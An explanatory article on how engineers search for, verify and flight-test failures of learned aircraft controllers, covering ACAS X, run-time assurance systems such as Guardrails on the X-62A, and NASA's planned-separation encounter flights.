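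The method can also compare two systems by rewarding encounters in which one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting encounters and found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. In some of the 28, ACAS X had waited longer before giving an instruction, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts. Developers can use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

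### Newer searches on drones

Simulation time limits all these methods. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how close a PX4 drone would come to two box-shaped obstacles, using 2,716 simulated flights to train and check it. They then used the network to screen large batches of random obstacle layouts and ran only the most promising ones in the full simulator. On average, 42 percent of the selected layouts brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10 percent of the random layouts.

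To avoid retraining the network for every mission, Shrinah and colleagues shifted and rotated each new flight leg to line up with the one used in training. Predictions carried over poorly between some missions, because a drone's response also depends on factors such as its speed and the path it has just flown. This kind of screening can also miss dangerous layouts, because nobody simulates a layout that the network wrongly predicts is safe.

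Other searches target errors in the autopilot's logic. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) started from a hazard analysis and used fuzzing to generate many combinations of flight mode, operator command and timing. In one test, the operator switched the drone to a manual mode during take-off. The switch failed in all 20 runs when made within the first second, in 65 percent of runs when made after one to five seconds, and in none when made later. It failed only while the autopilot was still in its initial take-off mode, so the delay itself was not the cause.

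Software can also write the tests. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a system in which one program suggests possible flaws in open-source autopilots and another writes a simulator test for each. The second program produced a valid test for 46 of 50 suspected flaws within three attempts. A test counted as valid if it ran and matched the suspected flaw, so the figure does not show how many of the flaws were real.

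### Proving that no failure exists

Every search checks one case at a time, whereas formal verification is an attempt to prove that no case in a mathematical model ends in failure.

Collision avoidance was an early use of neural network verification. ACAS X stores its decisions in large tables, and a neural network can replace a table using much less memory. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built simplified systems modelled on ACAS X. Their networks for climb and descent instructions took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and gave the same instruction as the table 94.9 percent of the time. A safety proof had to establish whether the remaining differences were dangerous.

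Julian and Kochenderfer divided encounters into 653,600 boxes. Each box covered a small range of height differences and of the ownship's vertical speeds, at a given time before the aircraft would meet horizontally. For each box, a verification program found every instruction the networks could give inside it. The method then calculated every box the aircraft could reach one second later under those instructions. It repeated this step until the aircraft could reach a near mid-air collision or the set of reachable boxes stopped changing. If the set stopped changing first, no encounter within the model could end in a near mid-air collision.

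The calculation overestimates the range of movements the real system can make, so a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe. Search can find a failure in the simulator but cannot show that none exists.

The vertical proof assumed that the intruder flew level. It held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. It also failed when the pilot responded three seconds late, because the networks could keep reversing their instructions before the pilot had obeyed the last one. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made the proof hold again.

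The assumptions were tighter for networks that gave turn instructions. The proof assumed that both aircraft flew at constant speed, with the ownship slightly faster, and that the intruder flew straight. Loosening the turn limits even slightly broke the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained more cautious networks, which gave more alerts and remained provably safe when the intruder could turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second, compared with 3 degrees per second for a standard turn in instrument flying. They could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5 percent, or when both aircraft had the same speed.

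In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues verified larger networks made for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. They proved that five of its 45 networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude, were safe in ten types of encounter over a range of starting positions. They too assumed constant speeds and simplified motion, and gave the networks the exact positions of both aircraft. They say that the ten types do not cover every possible encounter.

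These proofs are strong evidence about the networks' logic but much weaker evidence about an aircraft that has imperfect sensors and flies among traffic that turns normally. They also help plan tests, because each assumption that breaks a proof is a condition worth trying in the simulator and then in the air.

### From a simulated failure to a test card

Engineers begin by replaying the failure and removing one condition at a time, as Fremont and colleagues did with the shadow. They also ask whether the failure could happen outside the simulator. For one of the ACAS X failures, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether real aircraft would ever reach the starting position.

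A search may return hundreds of versions of the same failure, too many to test in flight. Chambers and colleagues used software to group similar failures. From each group they took the most typical and least typical cases, then ran more tests around both to find which conditions mattered. They also checked the simulated outcomes in field tests with real drones. A team should run such field tests before it redesigns an aircraft, because a failure may come from an error in the simulator. A simulator that produces false failures may also miss real ones.

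For TaxiNet, a test card might specify one run on a clear afternoon and another from the same starting point under cloud. If the shadow is the cause, only the first should go wrong. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, 10 degrees off its heading, and a safety pilot needs two seconds to take over. It will move about 1.7 metres further sideways before the pilot corrects it. An abort rule at 3 metres from the centreline would then keep it within about 5 metres, well inside the edge of a 30-metre-wide runway.

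A near mid-air collision is harder to reproduce in flight because, according to Katz and colleagues, development flights use only encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely separated throughout. A team can keep the timing and turns that caused the failure, but it has to add distance between the aircraft. The flights also help correct the simulator, as when the ACAS Xa team used data from its 279 encounters to update and validate its simulation tools.

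### When the search finds nothing

In the two-aircraft tests of ACAS X, 82 of the 100 searches found no near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or the search missed one.

Schmidt and Pretschner showed that such misses happen. After their genetic algorithm found no violations among stationary obstacles, they tried 15 search methods on five types of situation with only such obstacles. One method alternated between the genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, which moves a group of test cases towards the best ones found so far. It found a violation in a type of situation that had seemed safe when they used the genetic algorithm alone. Even this method, the best of the 15, missed several of the worst cases that others found. In her thesis, *Testing the Safe Behavior of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Scenario-Based Testing*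 (2023), Schmidt concludes that teams need to run several search methods. This takes a lot of computing time, as a single round of the 15-method comparison took 52 days.

No search method can find a cause that the simulator leaves out, such as rain in StellaUAV or sensor noise in the ACAS X tests. TaxiNet's requirement covered only distance from the centreline, so a run with violent steering could still pass.

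A team can test the search by planting a known fault in the software. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there are none.

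## Limiting what the aircraft can do during a test

The controller may still have faults after simulation stops turning up new failures. The test team therefore has to fly it so that a serious mistake won't destroy the aircraft. No single protection covers every kind of mistake, so most programmes combine several.

| Protection | What it measures | What it does | How fast it acts | How it can fail |
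|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range and altitude floor | Position and height | Keeps people and terrain far away | No action needed, since the space is already there | Other traffic enters, or the aircraft dives faster than planned |
| Geofence | Position and motion relative to a boundary | Turns, stops or lands the aircraft | Must start well before the boundary | Wrong position, or a wrongly entered boundary |
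| Safety pilot | Instruments and the view outside | Takes the controls | Seconds | Distraction, unconsciousness or a late reaction |
| Safety trips | The aircraft's own motion and control surfaces | Disconnect the experimental controller | Automatically, near a set limit | A faulty sensor, or a danger that no limit covers |
| Run-time assurance | The aircraft's state and the controller's command | Corrects or replaces the command | At every control step | A wrong model or wrong data |
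| Flight termination | Position and the condition of the aircraft | Ends the flight, for example by parachute | At once, but nobody can reverse it | Needless use, late use, or drift on the way down |

### Airspace and altitude

Altitude gives every other protection time to work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate, a safety pilot who took three seconds to react would lose at least 2,700 feet before beginning to pull up. The student's instructor, flying nearby, was still shouting over the radio when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A team should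 therefore base its minimum altitude on the steepest dive the controller could command, rather than the gentle descent planned on the test card.

A test range keeps people on the ground away from the test, but it doesn't always keep other aircraft away. In their Have Leash analysis, Hobbs and colleagues note that private pilots may use parts of the airspace over Edwards Air Force Base in California, and probably won't be in radio contact with the people running the test.

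A geofence is a boundary stored in software, which the aircraft must stay inside or outside. A jet cannot stop at a line, so it has to begin its turn early. In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the radius is

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A jet flying straight at the boundary at 200 metres per second needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn parallel to it at 60 degrees of bank, and about 7 kilometres at 30 degrees. It also needs some extra distance while it rolls into the turn.

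The Have Leash crew may have to enter a new boundary in flight as conditions on the range change. The analysis led to a requirement that the software first check whether the aircraft is far enough from the boundary, and from the lead aircraft, for the protection to work. Without that check, a typing error could allow a test point to start with the aircraft too close to either one to turn away in time.

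### The safety pilot and the safety trips

A safety pilot can notice dangers that nobody programmed the aircraft to detect, but may react too slowly to a sudden command. The X-62A, the modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental controllers, therefore has safety trips as well as a safety pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The school left the trips unchanged in 2022 when it upgraded the aircraft to carry machine-learning software.

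Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things still look as if they are getting worse before they slowly improve. The limits therefore have to leave room for the aircraft to keep moving the wrong way after the disconnection.

Gray, a safety pilot in the school's AI dogfight programme, also said that all its flight tests had been "low risk", which he defined as no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. This is believable, given the trips, the safety pilot and the system's long history. But the rating describes the risk that remained with these safeguards in place. A network that set off a trip on every flight could have received the same rating, so it is not evidence that the network flew well.

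The trips can also miss another aircraft getting dangerously close. Hobbs and colleagues list examples of what the trips may monitor: the positions of the control surfaces and how fast they move, angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed, roll and yaw. None of these has to change when another aircraft approaches. In Have Leash, the safety pilot and the run-time assurance system have to prevent a collision.

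Hobbs and colleagues require the run-time assurance system to stay within the trip limits, because a trip disconnects that system along with the network. If the trips allowed 60 degrees of bank and the run-time assurance system commanded 75 degrees to avoid the lead, the trip would switch off the collision protection in the middle of the avoidance turn. They had not yet settled how much room to leave between the system's limits and the trip limits.

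Some learned controllers already fly without a safety pilot on board. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in July 2023, after a hazard analysis. The agents received the safety limits as inputs, which may help a controller stay within them but doesn't enforce them.

### When run-time assurance has to act

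A run-time assurance system sits between the controller and the aircraft. It checks each command against the aircraft's position and motion, and passes the command on if it is safe. Engineers can design and verify this system without understanding the controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their tutorial that engineers also don't need to verify the system again whenever the controller changes. This is an advantage with neural networks, because retraining can introduce new faults.

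An aircraft can be within every limit and still be past saving. Suppose a wingman is closing on the aircraft ahead at 30 metres per second and can reduce that speed by 3 metres per second every second. It needs ten seconds to stop closing, and its average closing speed during that time is 15 metres per second, so it uses up 150 metres. In general, if *v* is the closing speed and *b* the strongest braking, the distance is

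*v*² / 2*b* = 30² / (2 × 3) = 150 metres.

If the minimum separation is 100 metres, the wingman has to start braking at 250 metres. At 200 metres it hasn't broken the rule yet, but braking alone can no longer prevent it from doing so. A half-second delay in detecting the problem and applying the brakes adds 0.5 × 30 = 15 metres. Doubling the speed to 60 metres per second quadruples the braking distance to 600 metres.

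The safe set is the set of all states from which the aircraft can still stay within its limits. In this example, a state belongs to it if the margin

*h* = *d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ − *v*² / 2*b*

is zero or more, where *d* is the present distance and *d*ₘᵢₙ the minimum separation. A designer who expects a delay of *τ* seconds also subtracts *vτ*.

The margin is sufficient only if its assumptions hold. If the lead slows by 1 metre per second every second while the wingman brakes, the closing speed falls by only 2 metres per second every second, and the wingman needs 225 metres. A system that allowed only 150 metres would let the wingman come 75 metres inside the minimum separation. This is one reason the lead in Have Leash flies a planned manoeuvre and may deviate from it only slightly.

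For more complicated motion, engineers may not be able to write the safe set as a formula. Instead, the software can simulate an escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state several times a second. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends somewhere it can remain safely, such as a holding circle, the current state is safe. This method works better when the surroundings change, but errors in the aircraft model or sensor readings grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre.

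### Switching and latching

The simplest design switches between two controllers. The experimental controller flies the aircraft while the safety margin is large enough, and a simple backup controller takes over when the margin gets too small. Auto GCAS works this way. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery maneuver, and if that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

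The designer also has to decide when the safety system returns control to the experimental controller. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe again. If the experimental controller immediately repeats its mistake, the two can alternate rapidly, which wears out equipment and jolts anyone on board. A latched system keeps control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft's path is clear, while other latched systems wait for a person to reset them. Latching prevents the rapid alternation, but it gives the test team less time to observe the experimental controller.

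A switch that acts too early can also cause problems. The Auto GCAS developers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots would turn off a system that took control without good reason. To find out how late a recovery should start, they had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from these runs that a recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not bother pilots. Such a short margin leaves little room for altitude errors or an outdated terrain map.

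### Choosing the closest safe command

A filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. If *u*_des is the command from the network and *x* is the state of the aircraft, Have Leash's filter sends the command *u* that

minimises ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to *BCᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every limit *i*.

The first part measures how far the new command is from the one the network asked for. Each *BC* is a barrier constraint, which rules out commands that would use up a margin too quickly. In its simplest form,

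*BC*(*x*, *u*) = (rate of change of *h* under command *u*) + *αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. When the margin *h* is large, the constraint allows it to shrink quickly. As *h* approaches zero, it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

In the wingman example, let *u* be the commanded change in closing speed, in metres per second squared. Under that command, *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*), so the constraint becomes

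*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

With *α* set to 0.2 per second and a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance beyond the minimum separation | Margin *h* | Highest command allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 450 m | 300 m | +3 m/s² (full acceleration) |
| 300 m | 150 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 225 m | 75 m | −1.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 150 m | 0 m | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network commands +2 at 225 metres, the filter sends −1.5 instead. If the network is already commanding −2, the filter passes the command through unchanged. A switch would have let the wingman accelerate until the last moment and then applied full braking. The filter is gentler, but it starts to intervene much earlier, and a smaller *α* would make it start earlier still.

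### An F-16 pilot attacks the limits

In September 2024, a team flew a related design called Guardrails on the X-62A, with a human pilot in place of a neural network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. In many of these test points, the pilot tried to break the limits.

Guardrails avoids solving an optimisation problem in flight. It continually simulates an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin *h* along the way. It then sends a mixture of two commands:

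command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

The constant *β* sets how sharply control passes from the pilot to the escape manoeuvre. *λ* rises from close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the pilot has none. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards the geofence at 20 degrees per second, while the escape command is 10 degrees per second the other way. With *λ* at 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the fence at 5 degrees per second. With *λ* at 0.9, it rolls away at 7 degrees per second.

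In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, and the jet stayed inside both limits. In another, Guardrails turned the jet parallel to a geofence, and the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll through it but could not. In the longest test, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to cross a geofence and an altitude floor and to exceed the load factor limits. The jet never crossed the geofence or the floor.

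The jet exceeded the load factor limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft overshot the command because its response was more complicated than the software's simple model. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The jet also bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. In some tests it lost speed rapidly, because the safety system did not control speed. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent such losses.

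These flights are good evidence that the method can hold a real fighter inside a few simple limits, even with a pilot who is trying to break them. The floor was thousands of feet above the ground, so a failure would have been harmless. But a neural network might test those limits differently from a human pilot, by alternating its commands much faster or producing a combination that no pilot would try.

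Several limits can also require different manoeuvres at the same time. Guardrails combines the limits by using the smallest margin, and its level turn works for both a geofence and an altitude floor. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes other systems that have a separate protection for each danger and respond to the most urgent first. Such a system might take the aircraft across a geofence to avoid hitting the ground, which is usually the right choice, but not if another aircraft is on the other side.

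### A neural network and a real intruder

Boeing and Collins Aerospace put run-time assurance around a neural network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the flight demonstration, which used a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. It worked in these steps:

1. The test aircraft received the intruder's position from its radio broadcasts, and a detection system raised an alert.
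2. The neural network planned an avoidance path, and a conventional backup planner produced another.
3. The run-time assurance software predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan.
4. It assessed whether each plan would keep the two aircraft well clear of each other, and a selector chose which plan to fly.

This switch chooses between whole flight plans rather than individual commands, so it can reject a bad plan before the aircraft starts to follow it. The published standard ASTM F3269 describes the general arrangement for uncrewed aircraft.

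The demonstration included ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell, and an intentionally defective network. The defective network was probably the most useful test, because it gave the protection something to correct. The team also used a verification program to examine the Boeing network. The program confirmed that the network always turned away, as expected, when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, an unintended behaviour that testing only a handful of ordinary encounters could easily have missed.

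A talk abstract, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, says the flight demonstration used run-time assurance to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviour in the collision-avoidance system. That claim is too strong if it means the aircraft could never do anything unexpected. The selector evaluates plans using predicted paths, so a good plan can become a bad one if an intruder turns after the prediction is made. The demonstration included a case of replanning to extend the period covered by the prediction, which helps, but that period is still limited.

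### NASA's drone among virtual buildings

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes NASA's tests of software that offers broader protection, covering several hazards at once. NASA flew it on an eight-rotor drone at its Langley Research Center in Virginia. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the software only recorded what it would have done. In another 54, up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot.

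| Hazard | Condition | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet away, checked twice a second | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too much position uncertainty | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Possible crash onto people | Estimated likelihood of a crash and of casualties | Land immediately or fly to an assigned landing point |

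If several hazards occurred together, landing immediately took priority over going to the assigned landing point, and both took priority over hovering. A separate geofence system, SAFEGUARD, continually calculated where the drone would fall if it lost all power, and commanded a landing if the predicted fall crossed the boundary.

The drone flew over an empty range, with buildings and crowds simulated in software. On one flight, it hovered near two virtual buildings, headed for its assigned landing point when it approached a dense virtual crowd, and later began an immediate landing. After each response, the pilot took over, flew past the hazard and reconnected the system. The pilot could also use a relay to disconnect the research computer from the autopilot.

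The software issued the commands its rules specified, and the autopilot responded almost at once in nearly every case. But the rules themselves may be flawed. The drone began its immediate landing between two virtual buildings because it was flying over a dense crowd. In a real city, landing there might have brought it down among the people the rule was meant to protect. The fixed 50-foot threshold, about 15 metres, also suits only some speeds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs nearly 17 metres to stop.

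On another flight, the drone's telemetry signal weakened unexpectedly as it approached a virtual building. The autopilot's own failsafe reacted first and sent the drone towards a landing site. This caused no harm, but it showed that two protections on the same aircraft can call for different manoeuvres. NASA later studied how to coordinate such systems.

Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but not full validation, and they say a complete system would need an independent controller. In these flights, every protective command went through the commercial autopilot that the software was monitoring. If the autopilot had lost control of the drone, it might not have been able to carry out those commands.

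### Ending the flight

Flight termination is mainly for aircraft with nobody on board. It keeps the aircraft away from people, even though the aircraft may be lost. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a six-rotor drone whose recovery controller turns off the motors and opens a parachute. This is the extreme form of latching, since the drone cannot resume its flight.

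Deciding when to open the parachute is difficult. Lazarus and colleagues trained a switch in simulation with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and a penalty of *α* for opening the parachute. If the chance of leaving the area is *p*, carrying on has an expected penalty of roughly *p*, so the switch should open the parachute when *p* is greater than *α*. With *α* at 0.1, it would end the flight when the chance of leaving the area passed 10 percent. A higher *α* saves more drones but lets more of them leave the area.

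In experiments by Lazarus and colleagues, the learned switch did better than a hand-designed rule. The switch uses a weighted sum of a few quantities, including the drone's velocity, its distance from the geofence and the wind. They chose this over a deep neural network because the network would also have needed verification.

The wind matters because a drone drifts as it descends under a parachute. A drone descending from 100 metres at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 160 metres in that time. If the boundary is downwind and closer than that, the drone will land outside it even if the termination system works perfectly.

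### Testing the protection with a bad controller

A good controller rarely triggers the protection, so a team that flies only with a good one could approve the protection without seeing it act. Have Leash uses a scripted controller for some of its filter tests, which solves this problem if the script flies badly enough to trigger the protection. The script could, for example, accelerate towards the lead at a chosen distance on every run. The team would begin with a low closing speed and a computer-generated lead, and compare the distance at which the protection acts with the calculated distance. It should then try other faults, such as rapidly alternating commands, a command that sticks at its maximum, and no command at all, because a protection that handles a steady turn towards the lead may still fail when the commands stop arriving.

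The bad controller can also be a network with a known weakness. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration in which the team trained a camera-based network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors compared the aircraft's position with the runway centreline and commanded it to slow down or stop when necessary. Collins Aerospace reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the monitors don't have to stop the aircraft on the runway for every brief error.

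Before the protection can control the aircraft, it should fly for a while in recording mode, as in NASA's first 61 flights. In the earlier rejoin test that Montes studied, the automatic collision-avoidance system also just recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. Recording mode is an easy way to find false alarms, but it doesn't test whether the escape manoeuvre works or what happens when control returns to the experimental controller.

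Some safeguards may still never act in flight. NASA's software included a check that could refuse a protective command if it didn't suit the state of the autopilot. All the commands sent during the flights were valid, so the evidence that the check can refuse one comes from laboratory tests. A team can test such a check in flight by deliberately sending an invalid command at a safe height. Interventions also make it harder to count the controller's successes later, so the team should keep the scripted runs separate from the runs that evaluate the network.

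### Failures that defeat several layers

A shared fault can make several layers of protection much more likely to fail together. If three protections each fail once in 1,000 emergencies, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion emergencies. If one shared fault also disables all three once in 10,000 emergencies, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher, and improving any one of the three would hardly change it.

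Shared data is the most obvious example. In Have Leash, the network, the run-time assurance system, the safety trips and the pilot's displays all receive the same position reports. If the lead's reported position is 300 feet too far ahead, the network will fly too close, and the run-time assurance system won't prevent this, because it uses the same wrong position. The trips will detect nothing unusual in the wingman's speed or bank. Only a pilot looking out of the window has independent information, so the rules about keeping the lead in sight and flying only in daylight and clear weather matter more than they might seem to. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of GPS and loss of data among the conditions that can lead to several hazards at once.

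Software can reject some bad data with a reasonableness check. An aircraft flying at 500 feet per second should move about 50 feet in a tenth of a second, so a jump of 300 feet in that time is clearly an error. A slow drift is harder to catch because an error that grows by 5 feet per second looks plausible in each report, even though it reaches 300 feet after a minute.

Using different kinds of sensor is a better defence, but they may be less independent than they look. Cofer's taxiing system had three position monitors, which used GPS, a camera and inertial sensors. The inertial monitor could keep working if the other two failed, but it started from their last best estimate, so a 3-metre error in that estimate would carry over. The GPS monitor also took corrections from the camera, and the neural network it was supposed to check relied on a camera too. Glare or a shadow across the centreline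 could therefore mislead both the network and the monitors.

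## Flying near-collisions with planned separation

Position errors matter most when two real aircraft fly towards each other on purpose. In a test with planned separation, the team lays out two paths that come close but never meet, so the aircraft should miss each other even if the software under test, the pilots and every onboard protection do nothing. This only works if both aircraft are where their instruments show them to be. The paths must also come close enough for the software to react.

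Some fighter collision-avoidance trials use virtual intruders, which can't collide with the test aircraft. A real intruder also tests whether the radar can detect it and whether the crew can see it through haze.

NASA flew more than 200 encounters of this kind in the summer of 2015, in Flight Test 3 at Edwards Air Force Base. The ownship was Ikhana, a Predator B drone flown from the ground, and one or two aircraft with pilots on board acted as intruders. A drone has nobody on board to look out for traffic, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system, which locates other aircraft by radar and radio and shows the remote pilot how to stay "well clear" of them. NASA tested several of these systems, along with a new radar and the older collision-avoidance system TCAS. *Operational Overview for UAS Integration in the NAS Project Flight Test Series* (Valkov, Sternberg and Marston, 2018) describes how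 the team ran the flights and what went wrong.

### Working back from the closest point

The planners worked out each encounter backwards from the closest point of approach. Most runs lasted three minutes. An aircraft with a ground speed of 150 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in that time, so it started that far back along its course. In a head-on encounter with both aircraft at that speed, they started 15 nautical miles apart. Other intruders came from the side or from behind, or turned into Ikhana's path partway through.

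The planners then moved the two paths apart, always keeping at least 200 feet of vertical separation. If the vertical gap was 500 feet or less, they also shifted the intruder's path half a nautical mile (about 3,000 feet) to one side.

Each encounter had its own test card, half for Ikhana's crew and half for the intruder's. Each half listed the course, speed and starting altitude, an altitude to hold between runs, and another to fly to after an abort. Ikhana's half also listed a route the drone would follow by itself if it lost its radio link. The layout came from an ACAS Xu test in late 2014, which Marston and Baca document in *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (2015).

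Some test cards called for a fly-through, in which both aircraft held their planned paths regardless of alerts. Researchers could then compare the software's predicted miss distance with the actual one. On other cards, Ikhana's pilot followed the software's guidance, or the drone responded to TCAS automatically. Once the drone manoeuvres off its planned path, the planned separation no longer holds.

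### One run, from start to reset

The crews had ten minutes for each encounter, including the time to set it up. A typical run went as follows:

1. The aircraft wait at altitudes at least 1,000 feet apart. The intruder does not move to its starting altitude until Ikhana is back at its own waiting altitude.
2. At an agreed second, each aircraft crosses its starting point on the planned course.
3. Two minutes before the closest point, the test conductor in the control room checks the timing. If either aircraft is more than five to ten seconds early or late, depending on the card, the crews reset and start again.
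4. In the last minute, the run ends if any aircraft strays too far from its planned track or altitude.
5. Before the aircraft are within one nautical mile of each other, every crew in a piloted aircraft has to see the others, if the vertical gap is under 500 feet.
6. The aircraft pass, return to their separate waiting altitudes, and turn to the next card.

Wind made timing difficult. A pilot who flies a 7.5-mile leg at an airspeed of 150 knots into an unexpected 20-knot headwind arrives 28 seconds late. Most cards therefore specified speed over the ground. When researchers wanted a climb or descent flown at a constant airspeed, the conductor asked the crew for the wind, entered it in a spreadsheet, and told them how many seconds early or late to begin.

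The daily logs list 212 runs, including repeats, and the operations team graded about 30 of them as bad. In roughly half of those, an aircraft was early, late or at the wrong speed. Pilots often improved their timing by adjusting speed or heading during a run, but these changes disturbed the software's predictions. Two of the research teams asked for steadier flying in future tests, as long as the aircraft began the run within the timing limits.

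### The rules for stopping

Anyone taking part could call an abort. These were the main mission rules for the encounters with Ikhana.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Weather | Fly only with at least 3 miles' visibility and 1,000 feet clear of cloud above and below |
| Smallest gap | Plan at least 200 feet of vertical separation |
| Altimeters | Compare them in formation before any run with a gap under 500 feet |
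| Navigation | Abort a run with a gap under 500 feet if the predicted position error exceeds 0.1 nautical miles |
| Track | Abort if any aircraft is more than 0.1 nautical miles off track in the last minute |
| Altitude | Abort if any aircraft is more than 50 feet off altitude, towards another, in the last minute |
| Sight | Abort if a piloted aircraft's crew can't see all the others inside 1 nautical mile, when the gap is under 500 feet |
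| Automatic manoeuvres | Abort if Ikhana starts to move in the opposite direction to the one expected |
| Radio link | Abort if Ikhana loses its direct link to the ground |

Another rule barred intruder pilots from following a TCAS instruction that conflicted with the agreed abort procedure, unless they believed an aircraft other than Ikhana had caused it and they knew where Ikhana was. Pilots should normally obey TCAS, but in these tests each crew's escape depended on the other crew following the card, and an unexpected climb could have taken the intruder into the space reserved for Ikhana.

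### Two altimeters and a 200-foot gap

An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into height. US rules require an aircraft's system to be accurate to within 75 feet when the crew checks it against the known height of the airfield. Suppose the upper aircraft is 75 feet lower than its altimeter shows, and the lower aircraft is 75 feet higher. The true gap is then

200 − 75 − 75 = 50 feet.

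The abort rule also lets each aircraft drift up to 50 feet towards the other, which removes another 100 feet of vertical separation. The two aircraft could therefore reach the same height even if both altimeters were within the legal limit and nobody broke a mission rule.

To prevent this, each intruder first joined Ikhana in close formation at 13,000 feet and 140 knots, similar to the conditions of most encounters. Both crews set the same reference pressure and compared altimeter readings. Because the aircraft were side by side at the same height, any difference was an instrument error, and the intruder's crew adjusted its altimeter to match Ikhana's. The gap between the aircraft would be correct even if both altimeters were wrong by the same amount, so the calibration did not have to establish the true height.

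The altimeter on the Honeywell King Air, the intruder on most flights, usually read 60 feet higher than Ikhana's. The altimeter on another aircraft, NASA 865, read 100 feet higher on three days and 190 feet higher on a fourth. The 190-foot difference exceeds the 150 feet in the calculation above because altimeter errors also change with altitude and speed. If the crew had not corrected for it, a planned gap of 200 feet with NASA 865 on top would have been only 10 feet. Because the difference changed from day to day, one calibration at the start of the programme would not have been enough.

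The sideways offset gave much better protection. In a head-on run, if both aircraft drifted 0.1 nautical miles towards each other and both navigation systems were wrong by another 0.1 in the same direction, they would still pass about 600 feet apart. The team dropped its planned 200-foot runs because the same encounters had already produced the expected alerts at 300 feet.

### The call that nobody made

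The one rule violation occurred on 26 June, when wildfire smoke had made the air hazy. Two intruder aircraft were approaching Ikhana to set off TCAS instructions in quick succession. One crew came within a nautical mile, with 300 feet of planned vertical separation, without seeing the drone. The crew reported this only after the run, and nobody in the control room had noticed the missing call.

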